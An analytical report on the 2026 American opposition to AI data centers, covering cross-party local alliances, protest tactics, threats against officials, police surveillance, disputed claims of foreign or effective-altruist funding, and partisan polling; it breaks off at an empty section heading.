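The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues in detail for keeping the campaign to a single issue. Its writer, who lives in a rural North Carolina county, supports a moratorium but worries about the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. The bill emphasizes redistribution, job losses and climate justice, while local opponents talk about water, land, electricity and control. These opponents agree that the people who have to live with the result should make the decision. A farmer can believe that without having any view on labor law, so people with incompatible politics can work together. If a moratorium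 becomes a progressive program, rural conservatives may see it as "someone else's cause."

Elena Schlossberg, who opposes data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, told Fortune (2025) that the fight there had "never been red versus blue." In some of the closest local alliances, such as those in Murdock and Box Elder County, farmers or ranchers worked with environmentalists without settling their other differences. Humans First, which needed a common position on Trump, split after about a month.

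But avoiding these subjects is harder for some members than for others. A rancher gives up little by not discussing immigration at a meeting, while an immigrant may have to work politely beside someone who wants her deported. The principle of local consent also has an ugly history, since American towns have used zoning to keep out apartments and the poorer, often Black, families who would have lived in them. A group that argues only that residents should decide what gets built has no basis for objecting when its neighbors use zoning this way.

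A single-issue alliance may also end once the project it opposes is gone. Convergence cites the project that moved from Georgia to South Carolina as an example of communities being set against each other. A narrow local group has no particular reason to help residents of the next town. Within the same town, a defender of the single-issue approach can reasonably argue that members remain free to fight over immigration elsewhere, and that cheaper power or cleaner air helps immigrants too.

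### Using the contact to change minds

Nathan Kim, of the graduate workers' union in Michigan, wants the left to look for "the kernel of truth at the heart of each Trump voter's beliefs" and offer a socialist answer to it. For example, Theresa McCollum, the Trump supporter in Montour County, blamed "a society that has forgotten about the small person." Kim could agree with her complaint and argue for an economy that guarantees everyone's basic needs.

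Messersmith-Glavin hopes that "hard discussions" will turn conservatives' anger away from scapegoats, such as recent immigrants, and toward capitalism. Stewart described a more modest aim, telling him she wants to build trust across a broad group so that people are ready for "the next thing we need to fight."

Convergence makes the most demanding version of the argument. Its two authors, an organizer and a researcher, have worked for several years to bring white people into multiracial campaigns. They argue that elites broke up earlier alliances of workers and tenants by stirring up racism among white members, and could do the same to opponents of data centers. They therefore want organizers to explain the tactic before anyone uses it and say who profits from it. In a place like Ashland, Kentucky, organizers would tell residents that billionaires, automation and AI, not immigrants, are taking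 jobs. The authors want white organizers in particular to do this, so that the people racism harms don't have to do all the persuading.

The paper's example is the Kentucky People's Union, the left-wing housing group that is joining the fight in Ashland. Its members studied the history of racism and learned to knock on doors, collect signatures, testify before officials and run their own candidates. The paper argues that most poor people in the region are more likely to stay out of politics than to join the far right. If that is correct, much of the work is recruiting people who have given up on politics, which may be easier than converting committed Trump supporters.

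The article doesn't identify anyone in Ashland whose views have changed. It reports racist and Islamophobic attacks on two politicians who campaigned on regulating data centers, Justin Pearson in Tennessee and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan. Those attacks show that the danger is real, but they don't show that a local campaign has split because of them or that lessons about racism would have prevented a split. Better evidence would come from comparing residents who attended the lessons with similar residents who didn't, to see who stayed when someone tried to divide the campaign.

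#### How a conservative ally might take it

Someone who looks for a kernel of truth in a neighbor's beliefs assumes that the rest is false. A Trump supporter who read the Truthout article might reasonably conclude that his allies want his help against the data center and hope to win his support for socialism later. Progressives have the same reason to distrust Chris Barron of Humans First, who talked about turning protesters into Republican voters.

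Talk of conversion also helps conservatives who support data centers. The Washington Examiner's *What the data center backlash has in common with ‘Free Palestine’* already warns readers that the backlash is a far-left cause spreading to the right. An activist who calls the issue an opening to resist capitalism makes that warning easier to believe.

Still, persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, and stating that aim publicly is more respectful than hiding it. The objection is much stronger against a campaign that conceals its aim or requires members to agree. No organization leads the opposition in Ashland, so a conservative who doesn't want a lesson on racism can attend council meetings without joining the union.

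#### Critics on the left

Left-wing writers who refuse to work with Trump voters on data centers are hard to find. The progressives who emailed Renee Spaziani before the Kenilworth protest came close, but they were worried about Humans First, not about her conservative neighbors. The World Socialist Web Site rejects alliances with Democratic officials, whom it considers "fundamentally aligned with the war drive." It wants instead to mobilize the working class, which includes many Trump voters. Activists who refuse to work with Trump voters may stay away, so the shortage of published objections is weak evidence that few people object.

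### Disputes over tactics

Allies can avoid discussing immigration, but they have to decide how to oppose a project. Most rely on petitions, hearings, zoning and lawsuits. Bernard told Unicorn Riot that he had seen people stop data centers with ordinances and zoning changes, and that delay alone puts pressure on companies that have borrowed heavily. In the same article, the ecologist Philip Loring said that "direct action works," pointing to Indigenous blockades of pipelines.

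Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026 supports Bernard's position, since most of the stopped projects were formally denied or blocked by a zoning ban. The count doesn't show what kind of pressure led developers to withdraw the rest. Disruptive protest may also have influenced some of the officials who voted no.

Some anarchists accept property damage because they see harming a company's equipment as different from harming people. An anonymous post on an anarchist blog urged readers to "smash the screens that are brainwashing us," according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The post did not name a target.

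Opponents in Ypsilanti have used both conventional and confrontational methods. A letter campaign, *Ypsi Township needs a moratorium like Ypsi City*, asked the township board to copy the one-year moratorium the city passed on March 3, 2026, and to deny permits to the utility DTE for the infrastructure the university needs. In August, the township paused major electrical projects. People in costume also smashed electronics on the lawns of local utility officials, according to Ground News' *Masked data center protestors litter Ypsilanti utility officials’ yards with computer parts*, which summarizes an MLive report.

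The utility authority later paused water and sewer service for data centers. The pause can't be credited to the lawn protest alone, because the Ypsilanti City Council had also voted unanimously to oppose the project, People's Tribune reported, and residents had been lobbying officials for months.

#### What the Ypsilanti agreements buy and cost

Members of Stop the Data Center promise not to condemn one another in public, which makes it harder for officials to divide the campaign by praising its moderates and asking them to denounce everyone else. They also promise not to help police prosecute one another, which reassures members who risk arrest. On May 24, 2026, Ann Arbor police charged seven people with disorderly conduct over a protest outside the home of Chris Kolb, the university's vice president for government relations. The campaign defended them in *Arrestees need your help!*, which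 described months of noise protests at decision makers' homes as nonviolent.

The agreements limit what the campaign can say to reassure other people. A member who thinks a home protest is cruel or counterproductive can say so in private, but a neighbor who hears no public criticism may assume that every member approves. The promise about police may also put off people who believe that anyone who witnesses a crime should report it. The agreements, as Stewart described them, contain no exception for violence. Members might make one if they had to, but a written exception would be more reassuring.

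Republicans who coordinate with the campaign without joining it presumably remain free to criticize a protest or call the police. This loose cooperation may suit both sides better than a shared organization would.

### Threats and violence

The most serious confirmed attack on a public official took place in Indianapolis. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democratic member of the City-County Council. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were inside but unhurt. A note left at the door read "No Data Centers," according to Mirror Indy (2026).

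A city commission had approved rezoning for a data center in Gibson's district the week before. Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* says Gibson voted for the project, but according to Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026), the commission made the decision, and Gibson publicly supported it and said he would not challenge it in the council. Police found evidence of gunfire at the house, called the attack isolated and targeted, and got help from the FBI. They had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the attack. The note strongly suggests a motive but doesn't show whether the attacker had ever belonged to an opposition group.

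Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group fighting the project, condemned the shooting the same day, saying, "We will not allow violence to define this movement." WHMI reported that community groups across the political spectrum also condemned the attack. But Heatmap found that most comments in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers" endorsed it, and the top one had almost 640 likes. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, said opponents' "heated and false language" had consequences, without distinguishing opponents who condemned the shooting from those who endorsed it.

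Officials who tried to stop a project have also received threats. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4-1 against rezoning about 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the board settled, allowing construction in return for a noise limit and a promise not to expand (Michigan Public, 2025). The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center* reported that board members told angry residents they hated the project too. In May 2026 the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears. "I can’t take it anymore. The threats," she said, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

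Eleven days after Zink's announcement, the protesters gathered outside Kolb's home in the same county. Nothing connects the Ypsilanti campaign to the threats against her. But an official who has read about Zink and Gibson can't easily tell whether a crowd outside the house plans to chant for ten minutes or do something worse. So home protests have become more frightening, even if the protesters' conduct hasn't changed.

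Other cases have weaker or less certain links to the opposition:

- Police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man in February for threatening to shoot a developer's employees, Heatmap reported. In March a California company sued activists, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved in its project.
- Deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a 22-year-old over alleged threats against a developer in a Facebook group, according to *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*, a notice carried by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center.
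- In November an Arizona grand jury indicted a man over a June explosion at a substation that supplies a data center. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) gives no motive, so the case can't yet count as an attack by an opponent of data centers.

The best evidence on how common threats are comes from The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The center, which studies terrorism and extremism, followed posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of the posts opposing data centers. Most direct threats targeted buildings and equipment, and much of the violent language named no place or person. Because the center mainly searched X and Reddit, it may have missed many posts on Facebook, where the Imperial County threats and the approving comments about Gibson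 appeared. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the center, told Heatmap she did not expect a large rise in violence against people but was concerned about more sabotage.

### Police monitoring and arrests

Police had begun to treat opposition to data centers as a possible security threat before the Indianapolis shooting. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, inside the Philadelphia Police Department, circulated a confidential bulletin about attacks on data centers. The center is one of the fusion centers set up after September 11, 2001, to share intelligence among local, state and federal agencies. The Intercept published the bulletin on June 1, 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer later confirmed the document, as it reported in *You hate data centers*.

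The bulletin said "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" data centers in the Philadelphia area, but noted "a lack of specific information on plans" to do so. Its examples included the anarchist blog post, a Facebook meme about sabotage and references to an anti-machine revolt in the *Dune* novels. It also reported that white supremacists had agitated against data centers online and that other users had discussed ways to attack them.

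The most troubling part is the list of warning signs, which includes not only small acts of vandalism but also calls for boycotts, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills." Police have good reason to investigate a credible threat to burn down a building. But complaints about bills are too common to help an officer identify a dangerous person, and looking for them would bring thousands of ordinary ratepayers under suspicion.

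Police spokesperson Sgt. Eric Gripp said the center respects peaceful advocacy and that its assessments do not describe lawful speech as criminal. Civil rights lawyer Paul Hetznecker called the bulletin "a very dangerous attempt" to make protected speech look sinister. The shooting four months later showed that violence was possible, but it happened in another state, and nothing in the bulletin would have predicted it.

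The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that fusion centers had regularly portrayed racial and environmental justice activists as threats. Karen Feridun, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, said law enforcement had also spied on her earlier campaign against fracking. She told The Inquirer that further attempts to silence her and her fellow activists would make them louder.

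Conservatives have objected too. Blaze Media accused the authorities of inventing a vague threat to justify "surveillance, intimidation, and arrests," though it wrongly attributed the monitoring to federal authorities. Its complaint about arrests has some support. Futurism counted 37 people arrested in 2026 by August, most of them peaceful and from different political camps, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). They included an Oklahoma farmer who spoke for a few seconds too long at a town hall and a Kansas teacher who clapped after someone else's speech. Such arrests may make the Ypsilanti promise not to help police easier to understand for conservatives who would normally dislike it.

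## Claims that outsiders direct the opposition

Developers, Republican officials and conservative writers have variously claimed that the Chinese government, national left-wing groups or effective altruists are behind the opposition to data centers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk.

These accusations tend to treat four separate claims as one: that outsiders give money to groups opposing data centers, that the donors decide what those groups say, that outsiders started the local fights, and that residents don't believe what they say at hearings. A tax filing can prove the first without showing anything about the others. So far the evidence supports little beyond the first.

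| Claim | China | National left-wing groups | Effective altruists, through Humans First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders give money | Yes, from an American donor in Shanghai; no proof of government money | Yes, but little of it is traceable to data center work | Yes, a start-up loan from an AI safety nonprofit |
| Donors set the message | No proof | No proof for donors, though national groups supply arguments and draft bills | Probably for its first demands; no proof for its data center protests |
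| Outsiders started the local fights | No proof | No proof of a general pattern, though national groups have helped many campaigns | No, the fights came first |
| Residents are insincere | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

### China

Kevin O'Leary, whose company wants to build the Stratos project in Utah, made the best-known accusation. On May 11, 2026, a week after Box Elder County approved Stratos, he named four people on Fox Business and called them "proxies for the Chinese government." He said he had looked into IP addresses, which can indicate a computer's location. *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* (Berger, 2026), a study for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, reports that five days later he told Fox News that tax filings made the Chinese funding "irrefutable."

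Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less specific, telling a conference in Alaska that "foreign-sourced dark money" paid for some of the opposition. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reported that he told Fox Business in May that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda.

O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). On June 26, Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo read an on-air correction about two Utah groups, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, and three people. She said Fox knew of no evidence that China funded or directed them, and that the network "apologizes for the error."

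The correction did not mention the Party for Socialism and Liberation or the news site Peoples Dispatch, which O'Leary had also linked to China. The case against them is stronger because it is based on a real donor.

#### Neville Roy Singham's money

Singham is an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai. The fullest account of his role, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), reports that he channeled about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. It also cites a 2023 New York Times investigation, which found that groups in his network often repeated Chinese government positions and had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against AI data centers that named Meta sites in Louisiana and Wyoming. Fox News reported that CodePink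 later circulated a video attacking Stratos.

Singham, a donor living in China, has paid groups that oppose American data centers. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government supplied the money or told the groups what to say about data centers. By July a federal grand jury was investigating alleged wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering in Singham's network, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Prosecutors had announced no charges when ADN Cuba described the investigation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledged in May that prosecutors had charged none of the network's organizations under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register.

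Several public accusations depend on the institute's report, so they don't confirm one another. O'Leary used one of its graphics in a video, and House Republicans cited it when they asked the FBI for a briefing. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster" in a letter to the Justice Department. The report had quoted that phrase from a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news site. The institute is a cryptocurrency advocacy group that wants the United States to lead in computing infrastructure.

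The report also treats a Senate panel on AI risk as the culmination of the foreign campaign. Bernie Sanders hosted the panel on April 29, and two of its four speakers were Chinese government advisers. But he had introduced his moratorium bill a month earlier, so the panel cannot have led to the bill.

#### State media and fake accounts

Chinese state media openly blame data centers for rising American power bills. Their stories may serve Beijing's interests, but China did not invent the claim, since PJM's market monitor attributes billions of dollars in charges to data centers.

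Richards found the same pattern in foreign posts analyzed by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Nearly all of the company's examples translated or reposted American work, such as thermal footage of data centers that PBS had broadcast. Alethea warned that the activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition." When Richards asked about the activity's effects, the company replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact."

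There has also been covert activity. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The users asked in Chinese for English comments and comic strips about electricity prices. Fake accounts then posted the results on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. This finding is more credible because OpenAI needs data centers and might have gained from a more alarming conclusion.

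In late August, X also announced that it had found a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200, or about 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X did not say how many people had seen the posts.

To check X's claim that Chinese bots had fuelled the backlash, Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so X's and OpenAI's announcements largely describe one campaign.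 Linvill's search could have missed posts without the hashtag, but X has published nothing to suggest that those got more engagement.

A Facebook page called "Indiana Life," based in Bangladesh, has 44,000 followers and repeatedly warns that data centers will harm the state, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). The analytics company Graphika told WIRED that such pages may exist only to make money. Graphika had seen no large influence campaign traceable to a foreign actor and concluded that Americans were leading the online debate.

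The timing is also evidence against a Chinese origin. Local opposition was already blocking and delaying projects by March 2025, ten months before the posts Linvill found. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who took a harder line on data centers in August 2026, said that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted "by listening to and working with constituents."

### National left-wing groups

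The case that national left-wing groups direct the opposition is stronger, because they openly say they want to stop data centers. *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), a report by the conservative energy advocacy group Power the Future, collects most of the evidence. Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025 and recruited more than 230 organizations to support it that December. When New York legislators proposed a three-year moratorium, a Food & Water Watch organizer told Wired that the bill was "our idea." The Sierra Club's Georgia chapter gives residents talking points and sample emails. Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition said that a national coalition had helped it develop organizing guides.

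These examples show that national groups coordinate, write policy and supply arguments, but not that donors direct the opposition. Food & Water Watch received $6.1 million in 2023 through the Columbus Foundation, which manages accounts that let donors give anonymously. Power the Future also traces money from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss. His foundation gave $9.5 million to the New Venture Fund in 2019, and the fund gave $100,000 to the Sierra Club's foundation in its 2023 fiscal year. But the fund had 823 American grantees that year, and nothing in the report connects Wyss's gift to data centers.

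The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a larger sum, more than $39 million from foreign donors to 12 organizations that oppose data centers. It does not say how much of that paid for work on data centers.

Power the Future argues that local groups read from a common script, but the examples it compares are unconvincing. On water, a Virginia letter mentioned "millions of gallons" from the Occoquan, a Wisconsin toolkit referred to "vast volumes of water," and material from Georgia cited the 6 million gallons a day that one project would need. People worried about water in three states could easily have written these independently.

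Two of the report's other examples suggest that local organizers choose their own message. Steve Swope, who opposes a project in conservative Coweta County, Georgia, avoids talking about carbon emissions because it would "alienate people." Elena Schlossberg avoids climate change for the same reason in Prince William County, Virginia. Power the Future describes this as left-wing groups hiding their agenda. But the local campaigns are leaving out the subject that national environmental groups care about most, which would be surprising if their message came from Washington. Schlossberg's coalition also helped a Republican defeat Democrats who supported data centers, which would be unexpected if the campaign were meant to elect Democrats.

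Whether outsiders started each fight has to be settled case by case. Food & Water Watch's work in Montour County, Pennsylvania, is one of the better examples of outside influence. Kyle Schmidt's group near Tulsa, by contrast, relied on small donations and the Oklahoma Farm Bureau. Opponents in Peculiar, Missouri, won a year before Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium. Sierra Club chapters have been active for longer, so the dates do not rule out their help in the early cases.

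#### The claim that Humans First is a left-wing front

Conservative outlets made a related charge against Humans First because Green Party and Democratic-aligned activists took part in its July protests. But even in Schmad's Fox News account, the conservative group recruited the activists. Although they ran some of the events, they did not control the organization.

In *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, Berrien went further and called the group's conservative label false. Berrien's evidence included the political backgrounds of two organizers from the group's left wing, which had split off in April. Berrien also said the group had retreated from its "America First" position by calling itself nonpartisan, but the nonpartisan phase came first.

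The remaining evidence is that the group's privacy policy mentioned Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. The mention could be left over from the joint organization, and a group's choice of software is weak evidence of who makes its decisions.

### Effective altruists and Humans First

Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which lent it startup money. The Washington Examiner traced early funding to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who belongs to the effective altruism movement. Some of Trump's allies therefore wondered whether the group was astroturf, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, compared it to a repackaged product.

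Amy Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that the group was already separate when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said, adding that she was raising money herself. Her denial does not address the center's loan, so the connection remains even if she is right about Moskovitz. A list of the group's donors since April would show how much it still depends on people from the AI safety movement.

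Some critics cite a much larger figure. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by effective altruists over six years. That total includes grants, lobbying and political causes across the whole movement, so it does not measure the budget of Humans First.

The founders probably influenced the group's message on AI itself. In May, Humans First asked Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which fits the center's concern with AI risk. But Joe Allen brought his own religious objections to the technology, and the visa restrictions the group proposed in October fit Kremer's politics better than the center's work. The group also made data centers a main campaign only after the split.

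Humans First cannot have started the local fights, because hundreds of opposition groups already existed when it launched in March 2026. Raw Story reported that Kremer took up the issue after hearing about protests in 2024. In The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, she said residents were angry because they "just woke up one day" and found a data center coming.

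### Whether residents mean what they say

Few of the accusers say outright that residents are insincere. Power the Future writes that "the residents at those town halls are real," and both it and the Bitcoin Policy Institute call concerns about water and bills legitimate. Jason Isaac, founder of the American Energy Institute, came closer when he told Fox News that most Americans who oppose data centers do so because of foreign-funded manipulation. His claim implies that these opponents are misled rather than insincere, and he offered no evidence that the funding had changed anyone's mind.

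In Ford School's *Green* (2026), Ben Green, an assistant professor of information at the University of Michigan, advised doubters to attend a town hall, where they would see that the people objecting "live in this community." He also said that if Beijing could change American opinion this much, it would use that power on more than data centers. This is a good argument against the idea that China created the opposition, but it doesn't rule out a small campaign to encourage it.

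In a March essay, Green wrote that the issue was "particularly opportune for Democrats," and Power the Future quotes the essay as proof of a partisan plan. The essay shows that one academic, Green, wanted Democrats to benefit from fights already under way, so he is not a neutral source.

Residents' actions are better evidence of whether outsiders direct them than other people's opinions are. Opponents of Stratos paid a fee for each protest they filed against its water application. Some copied standard text, but they may still have meant it. Many of the young people protesting in Kenilworth, New Jersey, live outside the borough, but Spitfire News reported that they are closer to the site than the officials deciding on it are, so it is hardly accurate to call them outside agitators.

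*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public distrusts AI, technology companies and new construction, and sometimes invents "phantom concerns" to justify that distrust. The essay is unsympathetic to the opposition but still treats the public's dislike as sincere.

### Effects on trust between left and right

These accusations make cooperation riskier for conservatives. If Humans First accepts help from the left, Fox and the Daily Wire can cite it as evidence that the group is a front. When Schlossberg avoids a subject that would divide her members, Power the Future calls it part of a plan to capture the right. An organizer who takes such criticism seriously may decide it is safer to work only with other conservatives.

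The China claim may have backfired with some people because it insulted both sides of the coalition. Tucker Carlson told O'Leary during a debate that he was "not an agent of the Chinese" and just wanted to know where the water would come from. The podcaster Candace Owens mocked the accusation, and Dragu (2026) rejected it in *Data Center Gaslighting*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American. The accusation also did not prevent two Box Elder County commissioners from losing their primaries the month after O'Leary's broadcasts.

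Trump's own words may matter more to his supporters. On September 14 he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that traitors should beware. Two days later the Justice Department warned that people who publicly further a foreign power's goals may have to register or face prosecution. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) interpreted the warning as aimed at data center opponents, although it identified no particular protest. In November, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups were lobbying to exchange more information about Americans with federal law enforcement. A Trump voter who laughed at O'Leary might still hesitate to sign a petition beside a socialist group that the government might treat as a foreign agent.

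Some on the left made similar accusations after the 2016 election, dismissing genuine opponents as "Russian bots," according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. DiResta, who spent years studying influence operations at Stanford, warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact."

Opponents could answer some of the suspicion by publishing who funds them. Food & Water Watch does not name its individual donors, although the movement demands openness from developers. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a lobbying group that blames China-linked activists for spreading opposition to data centers among conservatives, also keeps most of its funding sources private, according to 404 Media. A local campaign could list its large donors and any paid outside staff on its website. That would not satisfy people who treat all outside help as proof of control, but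 it would let a conservative neighbor see how much a national group was contributing before deciding whether to join.

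## Whether the coalition survives party politics

Trump called opposition to data centers a conspiracy seven weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Candidates in both parties were already campaigning on the issue. Some observers expected a national campaign to divide local alliances by party, as opponents of fracking had divided. Others thought local concerns and a shared dislike of technology companies would keep them together.

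### The fracking precedent

In 2014, New York became the first state with gas reserves to ban fracking, which releases natural gas by pumping water into underground rock. People with very different politics had opposed it there over concerns about water, air pollution, noise and heavy industry in rural areas. Alex Beauchamp, a regional director at Food & Water Watch, assumed other states would follow.

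Beauchamp told Teirstein and Yoder that the data center dispute reminded him of "the early days of the fracking fight." Fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign against fracking as an environmentalist scheme that would undermine energy production and hurt working-class communities. Only five states now ban fracking. Kamala Harris promised a national ban in 2019, and Trump was still attacking her for it in 2024.

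Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the same prediction in general terms. Once an issue attracts broad attention, she said, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else." This can happen even if no one changes their mind about noise or water. Party leaders take opposite positions, and voters who care more about the party than the issue follow them. A farmer who still dislikes a project may also leave a campaign they now associate with the other party.

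Fracking is an imperfect comparison because gas companies paid royalties to many landowners who leased them drilling rights, which gave rural households a reason to defend the industry. A data center developer usually buys land from a few owners, and the neighbors get nothing directly. Gas also lies under only some states, while data centers have met organized opposition in almost every state.

Beauchamp himself mentioned another difference, that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, but technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people." In a survey that Teirstein and Yoder cite, only 7 percent of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. Dana Fisher, who directs an environmental research center at American University, thinks the war with Iran has made people of all political views more alert to anything that might raise energy prices.

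### Opposition by party

Majorities in both parties opposed local AI data centers in a Gallup poll conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026. Overall, 71 percent of respondents opposed building them in their area. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the question follows the wording of one Gallup has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent.

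In that poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed. The gap was wider for strong opposition, at 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. Opposition was about the same in cities and rural areas.

Reuters (2026) reported a similar result from an early June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people. Fifty-seven percent said they would oppose a data center in their community, including two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans. About 77 percent feared that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in each party.

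#### Conservative and moderate Republicans

A survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found that 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, the program's director, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than other Republicans were.

Other polls do not clearly confirm this pattern. Pew Research Center asked how data centers affect things such as energy costs and nearby residents' quality of life, and Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues found that Republicans' answers differed little by ideology. Someone can think a data center does limited harm and still not want one nearby, so the Pew and Yale results may both be right.

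A CNBC poll in October suggests that Trump's most committed supporters are slightly friendlier to data centers than other Republicans. Among people who identified with the MAGA movement, 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home and 40 percent would oppose it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Among all Republicans and people who lean Republican, 24 percent would support one. But many conservative Republicans don't identify with MAGA, so this result doesn't contradict Yale's either.

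#### Whether the gap between the parties grew

None of these three pollsters seems to have published a repeat of its question in the autumn. Evidence of a trend therefore comes from others, mainly Politico, which asked Americans several times in 2026 about a data center within three miles of their homes. Opposition rose from 28 percent in January to half by October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

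Most of this increase seems to have come from Democrats. In July, 53 percent of Harris voters were opposed, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that opinion had become more negative and more polarized over the previous six months.

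The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that in February and March, 49 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition rose to 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Location in the question | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap in points |
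|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Your area | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Early June | Your community | About 67% | About 50% | About 17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Your area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Politico | July | Within three miles | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |
| Politico | October | Within three miles | 65% (midterm voters) | 36% (midterm voters) | 29 |

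The polls are hard to compare because their questions differ. Annenberg, for example, let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did. The best comparison is between Politico's results, where the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Part of that growth may come from the change in groups, since midterm voters tend to be more partisan than people who vote only in presidential elections.

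The partisan gap has probably grown. Both Democrats and Trump voters had become more hostile to data centers by July, but Trump voters more slowly. With fracking, the gap grew as Republican politicians came to defend it and many of their voters went along. There is no sign yet that Republican voters have become fonder of data centers. In mid-August, a Heatmap poll of 2,045 registered voters found that opposition among Republicans still exceeded support by 43 percentage points, according to TechRadar (2026).

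Much of the change also came before the campaign. In March 2025, 51 percent of voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26 percent opposed it, according to Change Research (2026). By April 2026, support had fallen to about 25 percent and opposition had risen to 65 percent. Local fights and rising bills explain most of that shift better than the midterm candidates do, because few candidates had begun to advertise.

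#### Opinions of AI and of the building next door

Americans' opinion of AI itself hardly changed while opposition to data centers rose. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, about the same as in the spring. Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

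The CNBC poll found the same separation among MAGA supporters. About 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and only 27 percent favored a pause.

These results support the prediction that local concerns can hold the coalition together. They also suggest that its members agree mostly about where data centers should be built. Many Trump supporters would join a socialist in opposing a particular data center, but far fewer would join an effort to stop the development of AI.

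#### How voters see the two parties

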